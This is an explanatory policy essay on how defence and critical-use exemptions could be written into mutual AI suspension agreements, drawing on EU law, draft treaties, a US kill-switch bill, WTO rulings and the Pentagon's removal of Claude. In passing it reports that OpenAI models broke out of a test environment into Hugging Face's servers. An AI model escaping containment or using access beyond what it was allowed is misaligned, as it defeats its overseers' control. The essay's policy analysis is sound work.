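# National-security and critical-use exemptions in mutual agreements to suspend AI

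## What a mutual AI suspension is and why parties ask for exemptions

A mutual AI suspension is an agreement between rivals, usually states, in which each side stops running or developing certain AI systems as long as the other side does the same. Parties to such agreements tend to ask for exemptions, above all for defence, intelligence, health care and infrastructure.

Suppose two states, A and B, each own AI systems that worry the other, and each agrees to switch off its most capable ones if the other does the same. Before signing, A asks to keep the system that warns its air defences of incoming missiles, and the systems its hospitals use to read scans and monitor patients in intensive care. B has no particular reason to think A is lying. But A's missile-warning system runs on the same sort of chips, in the same sort of guarded building, as the systems A has promised to switch off, and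 A will not let B's inspectors inside. There may be no deal if B refuses the request, but if B grants it, B will want exemptions too.

### What stops and what runs on

A suspension may temporarily stop the running of AI systems already in use, the training of new ones, or both. *Training* builds or changes a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting the numbers that make up the model until its outputs improve. *Inference* means running the finished model to get answers or actions, as a hospital does when it feeds in a scan. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. *AI chips* are the processors that do the arithmetic for training and inference, and the same chip can train a model one week and run a hospital's model the next.

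Both kinds of halt occurred in the summer of 2026, and both were one-sided. In June, the US company Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In July, its competitor OpenAI paused training after two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

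If the agreement halts the running of AI systems, A's hospital systems shut down on the first day unless A has an exemption for them. If it halts only training, they keep running and A needs no exemption, at least until it wants to change a system. For example, if a third country fields a missile that A's warning system was not trained to recognize, A's engineers will want to retrain it, which would require an exemption.

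Much of the advice on slowing AI that circulated in 2026 concerns development and leaves existing systems alone. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the research group AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Noahpinion, sets a stricter test, under which policy should target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible, or even speed it up. A suspension under rules like these would hardly affect A's hospitals.

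Running and training become harder to separate, however, once AI systems do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. In an experiment Anthropic published that April, Claude-powered agents spent 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, at a computing cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered roughly 23% in about a week. Humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, a model that writes code or plans experiments is doing inference, so if B let A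 "only run" a frontier model, A could continue much of its research and would need training permission only for the last step.

A suspension is *mutual* when each party keeps it only as long as the others do. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, and the same structure fits A and B. Both would rather stop together than race, but A does best if it carries on while B stops, and worst if it stops alone. B faces the same choice, so without some assurance both carry on. Making the pledge conditional changes A's incentives if cheating can be detected, because A then gains from carrying on only until B notices and resumes work. No court enforces such an agreement, so the penalty for cheating is B's return to work, and B has to know when to impose it.

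How much a party could gain by continuing development during a suspension depends on how fast the technology is advancing. Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks models can reliably complete on their own was doubling roughly every four months. If that pace held, a party that kept developing for a year while its rival stopped would gain three doublings, and its models could complete tasks eight times as long as its rival's. A lapse that would do little harm under most trade agreements could therefore decide the outcome of a suspension.

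An *exemption* is any rule that lets a party go on doing what the suspension would otherwise stop. A *national-security exemption* lets work for defence or intelligence continue. A *critical-use exemption* lets a party keep using a suspended system because stopping it would harm health, safety, infrastructure or security, and because no adequate substitute exists. Because of the condition about substitutes, a hospital whose radiologists can go back to reading every scan themselves probably wouldn't qualify, even if the change were inconvenient. A's missile warning might also fail the test if the older radar software still works.

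### Why A asks, and what B fears

Some of the systems on A's list keep people alive. A hospital that has relied on a model to watch its intensive-care monitors for two years may now have fewer nurses on the night shift, and it cannot rehire them within days. Missile warning matters to B as well, because A is more likely to fire on a false alarm if it cannot see what is flying towards it.

AI is already used to defend computer networks. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. A government halfway through repairing such flaws would be reluctant to give up the model that finds them. But Anthropic also said the bottleneck had already shifted from finding flaws to patching them, so a suspension of a few weeks might set defenders back less than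 one would expect from that total.

A also has enemies other than B, and B's promise does not bind a third state, C, that never signed. It also does not bind people who download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Axios noted that these models are carrying advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. Anthropic raised a similar concern, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious actors catch up. This is a good argument for keeping some defences running, but a weaker one for keeping the best ones. If C is two years behind, A needs systems that can handle what C has, and those may be much less capable than the systems that worry B.

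Parties also ask for exemptions to win approval at home. Before A's government can sign anything, it often needs the consent of the officials who would have to give up missile warning. A negotiator who insists on suspending every system may therefore end up with no agreement. A suspension that covers nine systems in ten still achieves something, though whether it is a good bargain depends on what the tenth can do.

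The tenth may matter most. B entered negotiations because it feared systems that could break into its networks or plan a campaign against its forces, and A's defence ministry will be quicker to call those systems indispensable than any others. A's scan-reading software was not the reason B negotiated. The skill that makes a model useful to a defender can also make it dangerous. Axios, for example, described Mythos as having learned both to find and to exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. If such systems are exempt, an agreement could shut down many harmless systems and leave the dangerous ones running.

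B also fears that it will not be able to tell a genuine exemption from *disguised defection*, which means breaking the suspension while labelling the activity as exempt. B may mistake a real missile-warning centre for a secret training site and restart its own programme, ending an agreement that A was keeping. It may also accept a false label and keep its own programme suspended while A gains a lead.

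Anthropic worried mainly that a party would secretly break the agreement. It wrote that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that their inputs are general-purpose, and that a party that quietly continues while others pause could take the lead. It also distinguished detecting a violation from verifying compliance, which is a higher standard, and thought even detection was much harder for AI than for other technologies. If A had an exemption, it could leave the building, the chips and the electricity use in plain view and would have to conceal only what the chips were computing.

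### Where matters stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no mutual suspension of AI between states was publicly known, although researchers outside government had drafted treaty texts for one. Evidence about how exemptions work in practice therefore has to come from one-sided AI suspensions and from treaties on other technologies, neither of which is a perfect match. By then, the AI industry had made a series of appeals, and Washington and Beijing had begun an official conversation.

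On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated option to pause. It expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic did not say which systems could stay on, whether a pause would cover models that serve governments or armed forces at all, or whether those models would be exempt.

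Employees of the leading AI companies made the next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the think tank IFP later put the total above 1,300. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They also argued, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026), that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The request concerns "automated AI development" and does not distinguish between company and military models.

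By September the tone had changed. On the 12th, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, though "progress will still seem fast". Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs supported a slower pace by the end of that day. They were discussing the speed of new development, and the measures Berkowitz (2026) summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* did not include switching off models already in use. Amodei wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

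Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed President Trump's opposition, profit and global competition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. They wrote that the White House did not want to lose the US lead over China. This makes a mutual suspension hard to negotiate, since it would put that lead at risk.

Chinese commentators had been voicing their own doubts since the summer. In June a page from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), noted that Anthropic's first appeal came days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. In July state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. The American proposals gave such readers some grounds for suspicion.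 On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's policy chief Sarah Heck asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, as Berkowitz recorded. Anthropic had reasons for that request, but a Chinese official could fairly ask whether the company wanted to limit both countries or only China.

Around 20 September, US and Chinese negotiators floated a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) contrasts Xi's position that AI must develop under human control with Trump's earlier, repeated dismissals of the idea that it threatens humanity. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis, Washington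 and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes.

The United States and China did agree on a channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' sentences side by side, and they match almost word for word, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Those sentences do not commit either state to stop or slow anything, mention military systems, or define an incident. The two sides agreed to sign a separate memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). IFP has urged Washington to use the AI dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would bring it closer to what A and B need. In its present form, the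 channel might let A explain a burst of activity at an exempt site before B draws its own conclusions, but neither government has committed to using it that way.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on CNBC an understanding between them on military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The two versions differ in scope, which leaves considerable room for interpretation about which decisions require human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

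Bessent described no obligation for either state to switch off a military system or stop training one. A rule about who must be involved when armies use AI implies that they will keep using it. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also told CNBC that US labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On the Monday before the announcement, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad.

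## How exemptions are written and who decides when they apply

State A wants to keep its missile-warning system running and to retrain it when an enemy fields a new missile. Negotiators could write this exemption into a suspension agreement in at least four ways. The wording they choose determines who decides whether the system qualifies and how much State B finds out.

A *scope exclusion* would define the suspension so that it never reaches defence systems. A *standing exemption* would keep defence systems under the agreement but put missile warning on a list of uses that may continue without anyone's permission. If the agreement instead made A apply to a named body each time, that body could grant a *waiver*. An *emergency derogation* would let A retrain the system at once in a crisis and justify itself afterwards. ("Derogation" is the legal term for a permitted departure from a rule.)

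| Form | Who decides | Usual test | How long it lasts | What other parties learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | The party that classifies its own system | Whether the system or its owner fits a definition | Until the parties amend the agreement | Usually nothing |
| Standing exemption | The user at first, perhaps an inspector or court later | Whether the use is on the list | Until the list changes | Whatever the agreement's general reporting rules bring out |
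| Waiver | A named official or body | Whether this case deserves permission | A fixed term, or as long as the body allows | The application and the decision, if the rules give them access |
| Emergency derogation | The party in the emergency, with review afterwards | Urgency | Usually a short period | A notice, often after the event |

These kinds of clauses already appear in ordinary AI regulation, an American bill, two draft treaties by researchers, and trade law. Many of these texts combine more than one kind, and a clause's label does not always match how it works.

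### Systems outside the rules from the start

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the sale and use of AI systems rather than suspending them, with heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as medical devices and policing. According to *Article 2* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, the rules do not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity involved, so a private contractor gets the same treatment as the ministry that hires it.

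The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A company that sells one system to both an army and a hospital must meet the Act's requirements, because the system also has a civilian purpose. The exclusion also depends on how people use a system, not on how it works. If A and B copied this wording into a suspension, A's defence ministry could keep running a copy of a frontier model while every other user of that model lost access.

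A ministry does not have to apply for this exclusion. It can decide that its system serves national security and keep using it, and the Act does not require it to tell the European Commission or the other member states. A court could disagree, but only if somebody learned of the system and brought a case.

The legislators justified the exemption in the Act's preamble (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state, and the public international law that already governs defence. These reasons concern who has the power to regulate military AI in Europe, not whether it is safe or whether regulating it would be useful. A and B would be in a different position, because each would sign largely to limit the other's armed forces.

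Lawyers have criticised the exclusion even within EU law. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that it contravenes earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. The distinction matters because the Act still covers public security. A system that searches phone records for a terrorist cell could fall under either heading, and the agency that runs it is the first to decide which applies.

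The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. A state may therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies. Matters relating to national defence, including the army, "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, and Article 3 attaches no such conditions to this exclusion.

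Other parties learn little in either case. The convention obliges each party to report on how it applies the rules to public authorities and companies, but not on which activities it has exempted for national security. That may be tolerable in a human-rights treaty, where a state that complies loses little if another does not. In a mutual suspension, however, party B's willingness to keep its AI systems switched off depends on knowing which systems party A is still running.

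### The American kill-switch bill

A law or agreement can leave out government systems without mentioning the military. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. The bill would give the U.S. government a unilateral power to suspend the running of AI systems, but the steps it lists do not include halting training.

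The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the duty as falling on "developers of the most powerful AI systems", but the bill's definitions are narrower. The system must have required more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

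If the Pentagon spent a billion dollars training a model and ran it on its own servers, the model would easily meet the bill's cost test. But the Pentagon would not offer the model to third parties or earn anything from it, so the system appears to fall outside the bill. A separate clause excludes any organisation that operates or offers the technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only", which could well describe a government department. That clause is headed "Exemption", but it works as a scope exclusion, because an organisation outside the definition has no duty to maintain a shutdown switch or report incidents.

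The bill would cover a company that sells the same model to the public and to the Pentagon, and nothing in it shields the company's military customers from a shutdown order. But an order has to be proportionate and can target a single account, user or pattern of use, so the Secretary could stop civilian access and leave the military accounts running. That would amount to a military exemption with no written test or time limit. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Secretary of Defense.

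Read literally, the revenue test counts only what the company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A model released in March 2027 earned nothing in 2026, so if each model counts as a separate technology, the company might have no duties regarding that model until January 2028. This may be an oversight. Homeland Security could fix it, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. In these updates, the department must weigh the need to cover organisations whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security, which is a reason to include more defence work. However, it could not use this power to cover purely non-commercial users, because the bill itself exempts them.

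Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not count as an incident under the bill. Covered incidents must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke a system into misbehaving). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. On the first point, a government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has entered another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model probably would still not meet the requirement about third parties.

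Outsiders would learn more about shutdowns than about exemptions. The Secretary would report each order to Congress, and the company would have to notify users where practicable, so the shutdown of a popular model would become public almost at once. A decision to leave a military account running would produce no such notice. The bill also protects companies' nonpublic filings from freedom-of-information requests.

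In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the congressional session ended. The definitions could change if the committee takes up the bill.

### Asking first and acting first

The EU's AI Act also allows an exemption when a system is needed quickly. A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone may sell or use it. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, a national regulator may let a specific system into use in its own country "upon a duly justified request" and for "exceptional reasons", including public security, people's life and health, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructural assets.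 The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

Although the article's title uses the word "derogation", this is a waiver, because someone other than the user decides in advance. A further paragraph adds a derogation in the stricter sense, for emergencies. Police and civil-protection authorities facing an urgent threat may start using a system without permission, provided they request it during use or without undue delay afterwards. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

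The regulator informs the Commission and the other member states of each permission, leaving out sensitive police data, and they have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the permission was justified. Under a similar rule, B would know when and why A had retrained its missile-warning system. But A and B would have to create a referee that both accept, as member states accept the Commission.

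Stopping and discarding would also be harder in a suspension of training. A could delete the retrained model if its request failed, but its engineers would remember what they learned building it.

Under Article 46, an applicant needs exceptional reasons but does not have to show that no adequate substitute exists, so a hospital could qualify even if its older software still worked. But the article only postpones a check, and the regulator must still be satisfied that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements before granting permission. A waiver from a suspension, by contrast, would permit the activity that the parties had agreed to stop.

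Regulators have little experience with the test, so it is hard to tell how strictly they will apply it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists later dates for the high-risk rules among the changes. Until those rules apply, developers have little reason to ask for relief from them.

### Two draft halts

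Researchers who have drafted agreements to suspend AI treat armed forces more strictly than the EU or the Council of Europe does. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on systems above a set amount of computation, initially 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Each state would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of anything larger. The draft has no waiver and no list of permitted uses.

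The ban covers use and possession, so it would stop deployed systems as well as new training. If hospitals in a member country relied on a model above the threshold, they would lose it unless the parties or a future agency revised the threshold, or the country left the treaty.

Miotti's draft names the military, so no party can later argue that defence was assumed to be exempt. The draft is less clear on how to establish whether a particular military system breaks the ban. Each state enforces the ban at home and reports its own large concentrations of chips. Later negotiations would set the rules for independent investigators and create the agency meant to verify compliance. The parties are to settle disputes over interpretation by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. States A and B could therefore agree that the ban covers military systems but have nobody to decide whether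 A's missile-warning centre contains a banned system.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop new training above set compute limits but let people keep using existing models. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent the development of AI far beyond human ability. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 mark by mid-2025. Miotti's text would forbid the use of models that large.

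Each state promises "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and to prevent others from conducting them in its territory. The draft has no military exemption, so the promise not to conduct such runs also binds a defence ministry, as part of the state.

Whether A could retrain its missile-warning system would depend on how much computation the retraining needs. Below 10^22 FLOP, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about a week, A would not need approval. Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, A could retrain an existing system only if it reported the retraining in advance, including all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved it in writing. Above 10^23 FLOP, A could not retrain the system without a special exemption. Many narrow systems might need less than 10^22 FLOP, and if A's is one of them, A would need no exemption.

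The middle band would be hard for a defence ministry to accept. Scher and colleagues expected that some training data would be classified, and their draft gives inspectors supervised access but bars them from taking data away. They also foresaw objections to foreign inspectors at military sites and allowed less intrusive checks there, but did not exempt the sites. If A and B were the United States and China, each would still have to ask its rival to approve a military training run.

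The draft lets a technical body authorise carve-outs for runs above the limits. These may cover driverless cars, medical uses, safety testing and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads the body. That last category is open-ended, and the draft sets no expiry date for a carve-out. MIRI's *Summary* describes the carve-outs more narrowly, giving safety and medical purposes as its examples.

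However, the draft lets A's rival block an exemption. The United States and China are initially the only members of an Executive Council, and either can veto any decision of the technical body. The technical body must also pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. A therefore could not obtain an exemption secretly, and might not apply at all if it wanted to hide the system's existence.

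MIRI's carve-out also uses a different test from Article 46. The EU's regulator asks whether there is an exceptional need for the system, while MIRI's Director-General would ask whether the activity is safe. Software that reads hospital scans might pass both tests. A model that finds flaws in enemy networks might be very useful to A's defence but still fail the safety test.

The draft separately permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. This exemption is standing, so researchers need no permission for the topic, but their large chip clusters stay under inspection and their training runs still count towards the limits. The technical body can redraw the boundary of restricted research, so a permitted project may later need approval.

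A state that crossed the limits without authorisation could not defend itself by citing its purpose, because under the definitions such work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If it trained a very large model without permission, it would have broken the agreement even if the model was only for missile defence.

The draft gives emergency powers to the Director-General rather than letting a state act first and seek approval later. The Director-General may change the thresholds immediately when "inaction poses a security risk". A change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. Scher and colleagues probably had stricter limits in mind, but the sentence doesn't prevent the Director-General from raising a threshold so that a state could meet a sudden threat. The other side could veto that change too.

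### Clauses that a state judges for itself

Governments have often wanted exemptions that let no outsider question a claim of national security. A *self-judging clause* is an exemption whose conditions the state invoking it decides for itself. The best-known possible example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

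The words "it considers" support the claim that the state alone decides. But the article also requires that the action relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades, governments disagreed about whether "it considers" also applies to these conditions. If it does, a state can declare an emergency and nobody may check whether one exists.

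A WTO panel first ruled on whether panels can review a country's use of Article XXI in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no power to review that decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued against review.

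The panel partly disagreed. It held that a panel can examine, as a question of fact, whether an emergency exists. A state may generally choose which interests it regards as essential, provided it does so in good faith and explains them well enough. Its measures must also be plausibly connected to those interests, but the state judges whether they are necessary. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency and the transit restrictions were not too remote from it.

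Saudi Arabia failed the plausibility test the following year, even though the test looks weak. A panel accepted that, during its break with Qatar, Saudi Arabia could invoke security to justify preventing a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel found no plausible connection between security and the Saudi authorities' failure to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programmes.

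The United States never accepted these limits. In December 2022, panels found that its tariffs on steel and aluminium did not respond to an emergency of the required kind. The Biden administration rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case because Washington had blocked new appointments for years. When China and Canada challenged new American tariffs in 2025, the Trump administration replied that WTO dispute settlement could not review issues of national security. Administrations of both parties have defended the self-judging reading, so American negotiators might well want self-judging wording in an AI agreement.

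If A and B adopted Article XXI's wording and a tribunal applied the panel's reading of it, the tribunal could reject an exemption for a tax office's chatbot that A had labelled as defence. It would probably accept one for missile warning during a real crisis. It could not ask whether a much smaller model would have been enough, since A would judge what was necessary. Almost any powerful model has some plausible use in defence, so the test would exclude less in AI than it did in the Saudi case.

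The procedure would also be too slow. Ukraine waited about two and a half years for a ruling. At the pace Anthropic estimated, the length of tasks A's models could complete would double more than seven times in that time.

Article XXI also lets a state withhold information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and this provision could do as much damage to an AI agreement. A trade treaty can still work with it because customs officers and importers can see a tariff. But if state A could refuse AI inspectors on the same ground, state B would have no way to find out what A was running, so A might never need to claim an exemption from the suspension itself.

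Even the two strict treaty drafts contain a self-judging clause in their withdrawal rules. Both let a state leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording familiar from arms-control treaties. Miotti's draft requires the state to describe those events and wait six months. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. Under both drafts, the other parties learn of the decision months before the withdrawing state is free to act.

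## How dependence on AI widens the claim of critical use

A party can claim a critical use only if it has no adequate substitute for the suspended system, and whether it has one depends partly on its own past choices. A hospital or ministry that lets its older methods lapse can truthfully report a few years later that it has no alternative. A waiver body would then have to grant a great many applications even if it rejected every dishonest one.

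### How an organisation loses its substitutes

Suppose State A's intelligence service gives twenty analysts a model that summarises intercepted messages. At first the analysts check each summary against the original. The summaries are good, so the analysts check fewer, and the service triples the number of messages it collects because they can now get through them. When analysts retire, the service hires people who are good at working with the model. It lets the licence for the old search software expire because nobody has used the software for months. By the third year, other offices plan their mornings around the analysts' daily report.

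If a suspension stops the model, twenty people have to do reading that would take sixty, and few of them have ever done it by hand. An inspector looking for a viable alternative to the model will find none, although in the first year the same office still had enough people who could do the work without it.

Managers sometimes encourage dependence on AI for sensible reasons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted a US official who refused to see any work that staff had not run through AI at least once, partly "to force that learning". Staff who follow such a rule get better at using AI but spend less time practising without it. Another official said that Anthropic's Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but an office that sets its workload by the faster pace can't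 easily return to the slower one.

An exemption tends to preserve the dependence that justified it, because a unit that builds a backup no longer qualifies. Suppose a backup would cost A's unit $10 million to build, a year with neither the model nor a backup would cost it $50 million, and the model is worth $5 million a year more to the unit than the backup. If the unit builds the backup, it spends $10 million and loses the model's $5 million advantage. If it builds nothing, it loses $50 million, but only if its application is refused. With these invented figures, building is cheaper on average in the first year only if the chance of refusal is above 30%.

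If the waiver body has approved nine of the last ten applications, the unit will do better to wait and apply again. Its claim will be at least as strong next year, and probably stronger, because more of the people who remember the old method will have left. The waiver body can threaten to refuse next time, but the unit knows that refusal will be just as painful then, so the threat is hard to believe. Renewals of this kind kept the pesticide methyl bromide in use on some American crops for years after its official phase-out.

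### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense tried to remove an AI system it had come to rely on, and its order included a critical-use waiver. The removal was over a contract dispute. No other state promised anything in return, and the Pentagon kept using frontier models from other companies. The case still shows what happened to a claim of "no viable alternative" once there was a deadline.

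Claude was the first frontier model to run inside the government's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February, President Trump directed the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

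The war with Iran began the next day, and people familiar with the matter told CBS News that the US military used Claude in it. One said it was mainly used to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, finding patterns and summarising them faster than a human analyst could. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* also quoted Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, who said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day. He said AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis, with a human still in the loop. Montgomery was speaking of AI in general, so his figure does not measure Claude's share.

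The military depended on Claude partly through other companies' products. The software company Palantir supplies it with Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, described a more limited role for the model itself. She said it sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

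Pentagon leaders seem to have noticed how much they relied on Anthropic's model only when they faced losing it. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, recalled leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations.

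In a memo dated 6 March, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and gave contractors the same period to stop using them on defence work. She would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that she reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

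This is a waiver in the strict sense, and it looks demanding on paper. Because one official decided every claim, units could not look for a more lenient reviewer, and Davies could compare all the claims. But she worked for the organisation that would benefit from every waiver she signed. That may be acceptable when a department is disciplining itself. In a mutual suspension, State B would be relying on an official of State A to refuse waivers to A's own armed forces during a war.

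The wording also does not address how a unit came to have no alternative. A command that cancelled its old software in January would meet the test as easily as one that never had such software. Davies could have asked about this when reviewing a risk plan, but the passages of the memo that CBS News and Alper quoted do not require it.

Davies told officials to give priority to removing Anthropic's products from the systems behind critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Her stated reason was that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with potentially catastrophic results for troops. In a mutual suspension, A would argue the opposite, that missile defence is so important that it should be the last system switched off. Whether a system should stay on therefore depends both on how critical it is and on whether the danger lies in running it or in losing it.

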